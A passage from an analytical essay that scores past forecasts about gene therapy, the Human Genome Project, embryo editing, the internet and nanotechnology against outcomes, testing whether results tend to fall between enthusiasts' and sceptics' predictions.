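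The outcome for ecological harm was more moderate. FAS had asked whether plants engineered to fix their own nitrogen might give rise to "a tenacious weed". Tenacious weeds did emerge, but because farmers sprayed the same weedkiller year after year on crops that tolerated it, which favoured the few weeds that could also survive it. Dozens of species now resist glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller. The National Academies called this a major agricultural problem. It has raised costs and led farmers to use other chemicals, but it has not caused any ecosystem to collapse. A forecast of moderate harm would have done well here, although no one supplied the figures needed to score it.

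### Gene therapy and the Human Genome Project

Gene therapy treats a disease by adding, switching off or correcting genes in a patient's cells. American doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. In December 1995 an NIH panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky reported that no trial had definitively shown a clinical benefit, and it criticised researchers and their sponsors for overselling the field.

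In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder that diet and drugs were controlling, died in a gene therapy trial from an immune reaction to the virus that carried the new gene. A few years later, several children in French and British trials developed leukaemia after gene therapy had repaired their immune systems, because the virus used in their treatment had inserted the new gene next to one that can cause cancer.

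China licensed a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, the European Union approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States did so in 2017. By the end of 2025 American regulators had approved more than twenty, counting those that modify a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. One of them, Casgevy, treats sickle cell disease using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Its list price is $2.2 million. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a rare metabolic disease a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed for him alone in about six months.

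Serious setbacks continue. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl in Shanghai died of a severe immune reaction days after receiving an experimental treatment meant to correct a mutation affecting her development, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). Her condition had not been life-threatening. The lead scientist left her death out of the published results and lost his job after a government inquiry, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). The Center for Genetics and Society (2026), an American group critical of human genetic modification, published an article comparing the case with Gelsinger's.

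Gene therapy has one checkable official forecast. In January 2019 the head of the US Food and Drug Administration predicted that by 2025 the agency would be approving 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year. It approved fewer than ten in 2025, which undershot the forecast, but both ends of the range came from enthusiasts, as with the 1974 nuclear range.

The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence all human DNA, beat its forecast as an engineering project. In 1990 its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. They declared it complete in 2003, two years early and for about $2.7 billion, although the last 8 percent or so of the sequence took until 2022. Anyone who had expected it to take longer than planned was less accurate than the planners. Sequencing then became far cheaper than either group had reason to expect.

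Its medical benefits came much more slowly. When scientists announced a draft of the sequence in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the American effort, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years, treatments perhaps five years later and a complete transformation of therapeutic medicine over 15 or 20 years.

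At almost the same time, in July 2000, Neil Holtzman and Theresa Marteau published a sceptical forecast, *Will Genetics Revolutionize Medicine?*, in the New England Journal of Medicine. They argued that genes would predict common diseases poorly, because most people who carry a risk variant never develop the disease and many variants each contribute a little.

After ten years, the evidence strongly favoured the sceptics. Nicholas Wade reported in the *New York Times* that Nina Paynter and her colleagues had tested 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease in 19,000 women. The variants added nothing useful to the ordinary risk factors, and asking about family history predicted disease better. Collins conceded in *Nature* in 2010 that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected the health care of most people, but he appealed to a version of Amara's law.

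Events over the next fifteen years matched Collins's forecast better. In 2015 regulators approved the first drugs to imitate a rare mutation in the gene PCSK9 that gives its carriers very low cholesterol, which fits his date for treatments. Doctors now routinely test tumours for mutations when choosing drugs for lung cancer and several other cancers. But most patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or depression are still treated without regard to their genome. The outcome in 2020 therefore seems to lie between the two forecasts, and closer to the sceptics' for common diseases. This is a judgement, because neither side said what share of medicine would have to change for its forecast to be right.

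### Engineered people

Fears about redesigning human beings are older than recombinant DNA. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the American and German debates, traces them to arguments in the 1960s about a coming "biological revolution". When the new laboratory methods arrived, the public often saw them as the start of that revolution. In 1975 the New York Times wrote that the idea of altering people, whether to ward off disease or "to create armies of obedient slaves", had come much closer to reality.

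Berg and Singer later explained that the scientists at Asilomar excluded the subject because they lacked time and thought such applications speculative and "certainly not imminent". In 1995 Berg and Singer still saw technical reasons to doubt that changing the human germline (the genes passed to later generations) would be of much use. They reported that many scientists thought nobody should even consider it without proof of benefit and absolute assurance of safety.

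He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, did it 23 years later without either. He used CRISPR on embryos to try to make the resulting children immune to HIV, and announced the first births in 2018. Three children are known to have been born. Other scientists condemned him, and he served a three-year prison sentence (*A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, 2025). *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing*, in Biopolitical Times, describes a 2020 survey of national policies, which found that more than 70 countries prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly allowed it.

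Pressure to go further has since grown. Entrepreneur Cathy Tie's company was the first to announce publicly that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies, although US regulations forbid it (NPR, 2025). That company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics (Undark, 2026). In September, Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics was trying to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

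The science has also advanced. Researchers at Columbia University have worked on base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, in human embryos in the laboratory. In June 2026 the stem-cell biologist Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called the work exciting and asked for a temporary moratorium on using such methods to make babies. Three scientific and industry bodies had already called for a ten-year moratorium, and reaffirmed that call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue that there is little medical need for embryo editing and warn of mosaicism, in which an edit reaches only some of an embryo's cells, and of unintended changes that would pass to descendants.

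The three engineered children are poor support for the middle heuristic, even though three is more than none and far fewer than an army. The people who feared engineered humans in the 1970s rarely gave a number or a date, and any outcome would have fallen within a range from nobody to everybody. The small number also reflects laws and professional disapproval at least as much as the limits of the technology. It could change within a few years if one large country permitted the practice, so it is weak evidence of where the number will settle.

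### Scores for the three claims

| Area | Bracketing claim | Midpoint claim | No-extremes claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory hazard | Outcome on the edge of the range, at the optimists' zero | Fails | Holds |
| Crops | Can't be scored; area in 2015 was 10 percent below the enthusiasts' forecast | Can't be scored | Holds |
| Medicine | Can't be scored; results since 2000 seem to lie between the camps | Can't be scored | Holds |
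| Human germline editing | Can't be scored; no figures, and no room to fail | Can't be scored | Holds so far |

The no-extremes claim holds in all four areas, because nothing in them has come near either of its thresholds. Genetic engineering as a whole can look like good evidence for the other two claims too, mainly because people average over very different results. The predicted laboratory accidents never happened, insulin arrived as promised, nitrogen-fixing crops did not arrive, and resistant weeds became a costly nuisance. Only the weeds were a moderate outcome, so forecasting a moderate outcome in every area would have been wrong for the other three.

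## The internet

Forecasters in the 1990s made more numerical predictions about the internet than biologists had made about recombinant DNA. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* also provides a better sample of their forecasts than a list of famous errors. It holds more than 4,200 statements that 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995, gathered in 2003 by a professor and 65 undergraduates. According to Elon University, they began with a list of 200 well-known internet figures, then kept every relevant prediction they found and did not grade any of them. Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte, who ran the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, are slightly over-represented because both wrote books full of predictions. Scoring only a few entries would also reintroduce some of the selection bias of lists of famous errors.

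### Users

Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted in 1995 that at least 300 million people would be using it by 2000, according to Elon University. That year the futurist John Naisbitt thought there could be a billion, and Negroponte also expected a billion, Grossman reports in *He's the man they call the digital Nostradamus*. The actual number was about 361 million, up from 14 million in 1993, according to Quartz. With Cerf's forecast as the low end and Negroponte's as the high end, the position score is 0.15. The bracketing claim holds, but the midpoint claim fails on both scales because the actual number was so close to Cerf's. However, both forecasts came from enthusiasts, as with the nuclear range of 1974.

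The best-known doubter to predict slower growth was the economist Paul Krugman. In June 1998, his *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* forecast that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other" (Krugman 1998). Two months earlier, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a US Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, had cited experts who thought a billion people might be online by 2005, and about a billion were. Krugman gave no figure, but any plausible one would put the score close to 1, so the midpoint claim fails here. With the laboratory hazards of recombinant DNA, by contrast, the people who expected nothing to happen were right.

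Krugman had based his forecast on an outside view. He reviewed Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations and judged that only about a third had occurred, compared with 45 percent in Albright's study. He concluded that technology tends to disappoint. Yet he noticed that the successes were mainly in information processing, the internet's own field. A reference class limited to that field would have favoured the enthusiasts' forecasts.

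The enthusiasts often predicted particular products correctly but got the date wrong. In 1995 Gates described a "wallet PC" that would carry messages, maps and photographs, and the iPhone appeared twelve years later. Negroponte predicted that video rental shops would be gone in ten years. Blockbuster, which had more than 9,000 shops at its peak in the early 2000s, filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

### The collapse of 1996

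Robert Metcalfe, who developed the Ethernet system for linking computers, wrote in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" during 1996 (column archived by Elon University). It didn't, and in April 1997 he ate the column in front of about 1,000 people. In his apology, *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) judged his forecast by the number of hours users lost in a single outage. He said he had been wrong because no outage had reached a billion lost hours. The largest, at the internet provider AOL in August 1996, reached 118 million.

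If the optimists' forecast is set at zero, the outcome scores 0.12 on the linear scale. The outcome lies between the forecasts, but it is much closer to zero than to the midpoint of 500 million hours. Zero is an assumption, though, since few people who expected the network to keep working would have ruled out every outage.

### Shopping

In *Newsweek* in February 1995, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, mocked the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. "Uh, sure," he wrote (quoted in Poynter, 2015). He added that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

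Enthusiasts were also too cautious about online shopping. Margherio and colleagues reported a conservative forecast of $7 billion in online retail sales by 2000. *Growth of Electronic Commerce* (1999), a chapter of a report by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, lists two forecasts of total sales to consumers for 2000–02, $6.6 billion and $24.1 billion. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) puts the online share of American retail at between 0.8 and 1.0 percent in 2000. Americans spent about $3 trillion on retail purchases that year, so online sales came to nearly $28 billion. This scores 1.12 against the OECD's two forecasts, which is an overshoot. The true overshoot was larger because the American retail figure excludes travel, tickets and share trading. In 1999, the U.S. Department of Commerce was already reporting that electronic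 commerce had grown "beyond almost everyone's expectations".

This is surprising because the forecasters had a motive to exaggerate. OECD's *Measuring Electronic Commerce* points out that market researchers would sell more advice if the market looked large. The motive may have had more effect on forecasts that included trade between businesses. The OECD chapter lists a dozen of those for 2000–02, ranging from $10 billion to $1,522 billion. These forecasts can't be used to test the bracketing claim, because almost any outcome would have fallen inside that range and the forecasters did not agree on what to count.

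Forecasts that shops would disappear did much worse. The Congressional Research Service's *E-Commerce Statistics* cites a 2002 government finding that shops had not been replaced on anything like the expected scale. By the second quarter of 2026, 17.1 percent of American retail sales were online, far more than Stoll's dismissal suggested, but more than four-fifths were still offline.

Stoll also said in the same article that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Newspaper circulation has since fallen by more than half in most developed countries. He also said that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, which still looks right.

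### Traffic that doubled every hundred days

UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet networks, estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days, and Margherio and colleagues repeated the estimate. At that rate, traffic grows more than twelvefold in a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim against evidence on actual traffic. They found that traffic roughly doubled each year in the early 1990s, grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, and returned to the earlier rate in 1997.

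UUNET's figure had therefore been roughly true for two years and was out of date when the Commerce Department published it. Over the three years to the end of 2000, doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic by nearly 2,000, compared with 8 for doubling every year. Telephone companies that believed the faster rate laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and many of them failed in 2001 and 2002.

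UUNET's error resembles Stoll's. Stoll assumed online trade would stay small because it was small in 1995, and UUNET's customers and investors assumed an exceptional growth rate would continue. No doubter gave a competing figure for traffic, so the bracketing claim can't be scored on this measure.

### Productivity

Many enthusiasts expected a "new economy" in which information technology would permanently raise growth. The boldest version was "The Long Boom", a July 1997 essay in *Wired* magazine by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, which described a world economy growing by 6 percent a year from about 2005 and doubling every dozen years. They called it a scenario and not a prediction, but Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom* quotes their later book as saying that growth of 4 to 6 percent was sustainable. World output took about 25 years to double. Dunn (2022), in *The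 end of the Long Boom*, called the essay's central idea a "smug neoliberal fantasy". But some of the essay's technical forecasts were too cautious. Schwartz and Leyden expected Intel to build a chip with a billion transistors around 2010, and Intel was selling one by 2006.

Economists usually test such claims for the United States against labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, about 3 percent from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2019.

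In 1998 Krugman put the underlying rate of productivity growth at 1.5 percent or less. Schwartz and Leyden expected the American economy to grow by about 4 percent a year, which implies productivity growth of roughly 3 percent after subtracting growth in hours worked. The enthusiasts were right for the next six years, and Econlib (2014) quotes Krugman's admission that he had been wrong to doubt the boom.

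Economists were having much the same argument in July 2004. The Federal Reserve (2004) noted that American living standards would double in 24 years with growth of 3 percent a year, and in 47 years with growth of 1.5 percent. Some observers expected the strong growth to end soon, while others thought that most of the gains from computers were still to come. Growth over the next fifteen years was almost exactly 1.5 percent a year, which gives a score of about 0. In 2023 Krugman wrote that, on the numbers, the sceptics had won "hands down".

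Productivity grew by roughly 1.9 percent a year over the 25 years from 1998. That scores 0.27 on a scale where Krugman's 1.5 percent is 0 and the enthusiasts' 3 percent is 1, so the bracketing claim holds and the midpoint claim is too close to call. But the moderate average combines several years near the high forecast with a much longer period near the low one. A constant forecast of about 2.25 percent, the midpoint, would have been too low before 2004 and too high afterwards. The enthusiasts' forecast did well at first and badly later, which is the opposite of what Amara's law predicts.

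Krugman's most quoted forecast was that by 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's. This forecast can't be scored because he did not say how large the fax machine's effect had been, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### What free services are worth

Enthusiasts can argue that official figures leave out much of what the internet provides. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what buyers pay for finished goods and services. A web search costs the user nothing, so it adds nothing directly. The search company earns money from advertisers, but statisticians treat advertising as a cost of producing whatever the advertiser sells. When a family stops buying printed encyclopaedias and reads Wikipedia instead, measured output falls even if the family learns more. Productivity figures have the same gap because they use the same measure of output.

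Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated the missing value by asking Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to give up the service for a month. Some users actually had to give it up for the payment, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The median price was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. The researchers calculated that counting this value would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth since 2004. Productivity growth had fallen by about 1.5 points, so Facebook alone explains very little of that decline.

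Other services may be worth far more. In a survey by the same group, the median respondent wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. If that figure is roughly right, the total value of free services is enormous. But search engines were already widely used by 2004, so they can't easily explain why growth slowed after that. In 2017, the economist Chad Syverson also found that the uncounted benefits of digital technology were too small to explain the slowdown. He calculated that it had reduced annual US output by at least $2.7 trillion by 2015, far more than any estimate of those benefits.

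Krugman adds that GDP has always missed important gains. It did not directly count the fall in infant mortality that came with better sanitation, or the cleaner air after 1970. For the enthusiasts' forecast to hold, the uncounted gains would have to be growing faster than before the internet, and he doubts that they are. The defence is right that people gained more from the internet than productivity figures capture, but it doesn't show that the true figure was 3 percent rather than 1.5.

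### Political liberation

In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (February 1996), John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told governments that they had no sovereignty online and no means of enforcement that internet users had real reason to fear. The lawyer Peter Huber had argued in 1995 that easy communication would stop governments and corporations from controlling information, and that Orwell's world "will not be seen again in our lifetime". CNNMoney (2014) contrasted Huber's prediction with the vast stores of personal data at Google and Facebook and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had revealed.

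Stoll had called the idea that digital networks would make government more democratic "baloney", as Elon University records. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates civil liberties, reported in 2025 that freedom on the internet had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. Neither the enthusiasts nor the doubters gave a figure, but if the enthusiasts expected online freedom to grow and the doubters expected no change, a decline is an undershoot of both forecasts.

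That verdict needs some caution because the ratings began long after Barlow wrote, and they measure how governments treat internet users, not whether the internet has made societies freer than they would otherwise have been. Protesters have used it to organise against governments, as in the Arab uprisings of 2011. But China built an internet filtering system and kept it working while most of its population came online, which is hard to reconcile with Barlow's declaration.

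### Effects that neither camp forecast

Some of the most debated effects of the internet come from social media funded by advertising. Metcalfe had considered advertising and dismissed it, arguing in 1995 that companies spend heavily only in media where they can measure the audience (Elon University). The web turned out to let companies measure audiences in great detail, and American online advertising grew from about $266 million in 1996 to roughly $259 billion in 2024.

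A few people anticipated some of the internet's social effects. Gizmodo's *The Internet?* reprints Stoll's complaint that online discussion resembled citizens band radio, complete with harassment and anonymous threats. Negroponte expected the network to create "a totally new, global social fabric", according to Elon University. A 2004 survey asked experts about the claim that larger online social networks would "enhance trust in society" by 2014. None of these forecasts quantified the internet's effects on political polarisation or teenagers' mental health, the two people now argue about most.

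The evidence on whether social media polarises people and harms their well-being is disputed. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left followed the news less, held somewhat less polarised views on political issues and reported slightly higher well-being. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Facebook's owner, Meta, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. After three months they found no significant change in polarisation. Both results may be right, since leaving a site is a bigger change than seeing its posts in a different order.

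The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. A few months earlier, a committee of the US National Academies had concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The question was still disputed in December 2025, when Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms.

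Even if researchers eventually agree on the size of one of these effects, it can't be scored as inside or outside the range of forecasts, because neither camp forecast it. A scorer would have to assume a range, and that assumption would determine the result. If the scorer treated silence as a forecast of zero from both camps, any effect at all would fall outside the range. The scorer might instead imagine what a pessimist of 1995 would have feared, and could easily choose a figure large enough to put the outcome inside the range.

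The middle heuristic applies only to effects that forecasters discussed, which limits its use even where its record is good. If a technology has ten large effects and forecasters discussed six of them, all six could fall between the camps' forecasts, and the other four could still make the total effect more extreme than either camp expected. Someone who used the heuristic in 1995 would have planned for a moderate amount of online shopping and a moderate boost to growth, but not for social media. A partial remedy is to list a technology's largest effects afterwards and report how many anyone had forecast.

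### Scoring the three claims

| Measure | Low and high forecasts | Outcome | Bracketing claim | Midpoint claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in 2000 | 300 million and 1 billion, both from enthusiasts | 361 million | Holds (0.15) | Fails |
| Users in 2005 | Krugman's slowdown, without a figure, and 1 billion | About 1 billion | At the edge, by the enthusiasts' figure | Fails |
| Largest outage of 1996, in user-hours | 0 (assumed) and 1 billion | 118 million | Holds (0.12, linear) | Fails |
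| Online sales to consumers in 2000 | $6.6 billion and $24.1 billion, both from market researchers | About $28 billion | Overshoot (1.12) | Fails |
| US productivity growth, 1998–2023 | 1.5 and 3 percent a year | About 1.9 percent | Holds (0.27) | Too close to call |
| US productivity growth, 2005–2019 | 1.5 and 3 percent a year | About 1.5 percent | At the edge, by the doubters' figure | Fails |
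| Online freedom | No change and growth, without figures | Decline | Undershoot, if the ratings are a fair measure | Fails |
| Polarisation and teenagers' mental health | None | Disputed | Can't be scored | Can't be scored |

The internet's use and reach exceeded what skeptics forecast, but its effects on productivity and political freedom fell short of what enthusiasts forecast. The midpoint claim does not clearly hold on any measure in the table.

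The no-extremes claim holds under the thresholds set earlier. Productivity growth doubled after 1995, but only in the United States and only for nine years. The claim would fail under the lower threshold of daily use by most people alive, since more than five billion people are now online.

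## Nanotechnology

Reactors, recombinant DNA and the internet all came into use, so their effects are on record. The boldest forecasts about nanotechnology concerned a machine that nobody has built yet, so nanotechnology's mild outcome is much weaker evidence for the middle heuristic than it seems.

### One name for two things

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, according to MIT Technology Review. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler used it for a more ambitious technology that would handle atoms individually, unlike "bulk technology", which handles them in vast numbers at once. Drexler's central machine was the assembler, a device that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. Assemblers working together could build large products atom by atom, as well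 as more assemblers. Drexler took the ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells by following genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can be programmed to build complex things.

Other scientists then used the name for research on materials with features roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Materials can behave differently at that scale, partly because a larger share of their atoms lie at the surface. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* calls this work "evolutionary" and Drexler's goal "radical". Most public money went to the evolutionary work. But The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, wrote in 2004 that the politicians funding it thought they were investing in Drexler's machines.

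### Abundance, grey goo and a trillion dollars

Drexler expected assemblers to make goods cheap and clean to produce, repair human cells and open up the solar system. He also described a danger that people came to call "grey goo". If a replicator copied itself every 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they never ran out of raw material. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book by Drexler and two co-authors, described a world of poverty in the mid-21st century as very unlikely, but also said people might build weapons as devastating as a nuclear war.

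Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and urged scientists to give up research that could lead to self-replicating machines. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that such technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would provide effective tools against poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s.

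Drexler was more careful about dates. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) points out that in 1991 he and his co-authors wrote "No one knows" when the technology would arrive. But in 1994 he advised people counting on its benefits to plan on 20 years, according to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier reported Drexler's estimate as under fifty years, a period that ends in 2036.

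Drexler made a forecast in 1993 that is easier to check. According to Elon University, he predicted that electronic devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015, so that a million supercomputers of the time could fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 could do roughly as much arithmetic per second as only one of the fastest computers of 1993.

The US government's forecast concerned evolutionary nanotechnology. In 2001 a National Science Foundation report edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge projected a world market of $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years for products in which nanotechnology played a key part, such as materials, electronics, medicines and catalysts.

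### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a tiny space. Controlling each one would take many manipulators, which would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and could not be released where the builder wanted it.

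*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the letters that followed. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

Smalley then asked what the assembler would use instead. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't build anything that is chemically unstable in water, and that biology can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry that was as selective as an enzyme's but worked without water, he said, chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

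Drexler replied by describing a factory in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together without enzymes or a solvent. Keeping the molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions, so each device could perform around a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches digits. If a combination gave the wrong product, the designer would change the molecules or their positions, or choose something else to make.

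Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the intended one, because the atoms have to move along a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few of their possible motions. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short". He also accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

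Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to what Drexler had proposed. His objection about chemistry was harder to dismiss, because Drexler could offer calculations but no working example. Even proving Drexler right would not have shown when the technology would arrive. In *My Critique of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson observes that we can work out what physical laws permit without learning much about how soon anyone will achieve it. He thought Drexler's conclusions were compatible with several more centuries of growth at current rates before technology reached those limits. A 2006 US National Academies review found that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates or speed of such manufacturing, and recommended experiments.

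### The experiments of 2026

More than twenty years after the exchange, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, carried out reactions of the kind the two men had argued about. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers stood three-legged molecules on a silicon surface, each holding up a pair of carbon atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from a flat silicon chip to create a reactive site, then positioned the chip above one of the molecules. With the voltage at zero, they brought the surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre), less than half the length of the carbon pair, until the carbon bonded to the chip. As they drew the surfaces apart, the carbon's bond to the molecule broke and the pair stayed on the chip.

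This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The researchers repeated it to draw an X out of 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair of atoms to one already in place, making a chain of four.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same molecule on bare silicon with less success. It deposited its carbon in only 54 percent of attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The team replaced one atom in the molecule's core and shortened its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. In this case, the redesign supported Drexler's earlier claim that designers could deal with unwanted reactions by changing the molecules.

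These results show that sticky fingers are not a universal barrier, but they are weaker evidence that a factory is near. The list of demonstrated reactions is still short, and the work requires a vacuum and temperatures of −196°C or below. Each molecule delivers one fragment before the researchers move on to another. At 93 percent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about one in a thousand, and an object large enough to see contains many trillions of atoms. Even *Mechanosynthesis*, an enthusiastic review in the cryonics publication Biostasis, which hopes such tools will one day repair frozen bodies, says the experiments do not amount to an assembler.

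Other methods have advanced further by giving up some of Drexler's aims. MIT (2026) describes a way to move tens of thousands of atoms in minutes at room temperature, but only within an existing material. Researchers can also fold DNA into designed shapes. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) lists stability, immune reactions and manufacturing among the obstacles to wider use. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who found Drexler's book convincing around 1990, wrote in a July 2026 update to his online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995) that even people whom Drexler inspired had ended up with more "wet, stochastic and dirty" methods. By December 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose assembler.

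### From grey goo to nanoparticles

Drexler himself moved away from free-roaming replicators. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes how his designs changed from swarms of assemblers to a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven, supplied with pure industrial chemicals. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. A factory could make parts for another factory without being able to survive or copy itself outdoors. They considered a runaway accident unlikely and worried more about someone deliberately building a weapon.

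That July the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence that self-replicating machines would be feasible in the foreseeable future, and then considered the nanoparticles that companies were already making. They recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, and that people avoid releasing loose nanoparticles into the environment until more was known.

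Later findings justified some of that caution. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight ones caused the kind of inflammation and scarring that asbestos causes, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white pigment that contains some nanoparticles, from food because its scientists could no longer rule out damage to DNA. British advisers disagreed, and Britain kept it legal. These are ordinary problems of chemical safety, and nobody has linked nanomaterials to illness on a large scale.

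The benefits have been larger. Manufacturers put nanoparticles in sunscreens, television screens and battery electrodes. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 depend on fatty particles about 100 nanometres across, which protect the RNA and carry it into cells. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, though mRNA vaccines accounted for only part of that. The fatty particles were developed from liposomes, fatty bubbles that researchers first described in the 1960s, so they could count as nanotechnology or as a product of an older branch of pharmacy.

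### A market that depends on the label

The same difficulty makes it hard to say whether the trillion-dollar forecast came true. Suppose a car sells for $30,000 and has $50 worth of nanoparticles in its paint. An analyst who counts only nanomaterials adds $50 to the estimated market size, while one who counts products containing them adds $30,000.

Two market-research firms produced very different estimates of the nanotechnology market in 2014. Lux Research counted the revenue from products that incorporated nanotechnology and reached $1.6 trillion, while BCC Research used a much narrower definition and reached about $26 billion. By Lux's count, the government's forecast was too low and came true early, but by BCC's the market was 97 percent smaller than forecast. The National Science Foundation's wording, about products in which nanotechnology plays a key part, is closer to the broad definition,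 but it doesn't specify whether a car with nanotechnology in its paint would count.

### The premise both camps shared

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about what assemblers would do to the world, but both expected people to build them within a few decades. Joy's worry depended on that expectation. He had admired Drexler's book in the 1980s, then stopped worrying after physicists persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and Joy reread the book and was alarmed.

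If the extreme outcomes require assemblers, then for any given date

P(extreme outcome) = P(assemblers exist) × P(extreme outcome, given assemblers)

The two camps argued about the second factor. If both put the first factor at 90 percent when it was really 10 percent, there was at least a 90 percent chance that neither utopia nor grey goo would happen, whichever camp was right about assemblers.

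The outcome was mild because the assemblers that both camps expected were not built. A compromise between their forecasts in 2000 would have predicted assemblers with moderately good or moderately bad effects, and would also have been wrong. Smalley came closer because he rejected the premise that assemblers could be built, though his reasons may not have been entirely right, since the 2026 experiments achieved some of what he doubted. Drexler blamed slow progress in part on the belief that his goal was infeasible, which he thought had discouraged the coordinated engineering it needed. Assemblers may have failed to appear because the task was too hard, because few people attempted it, or both.

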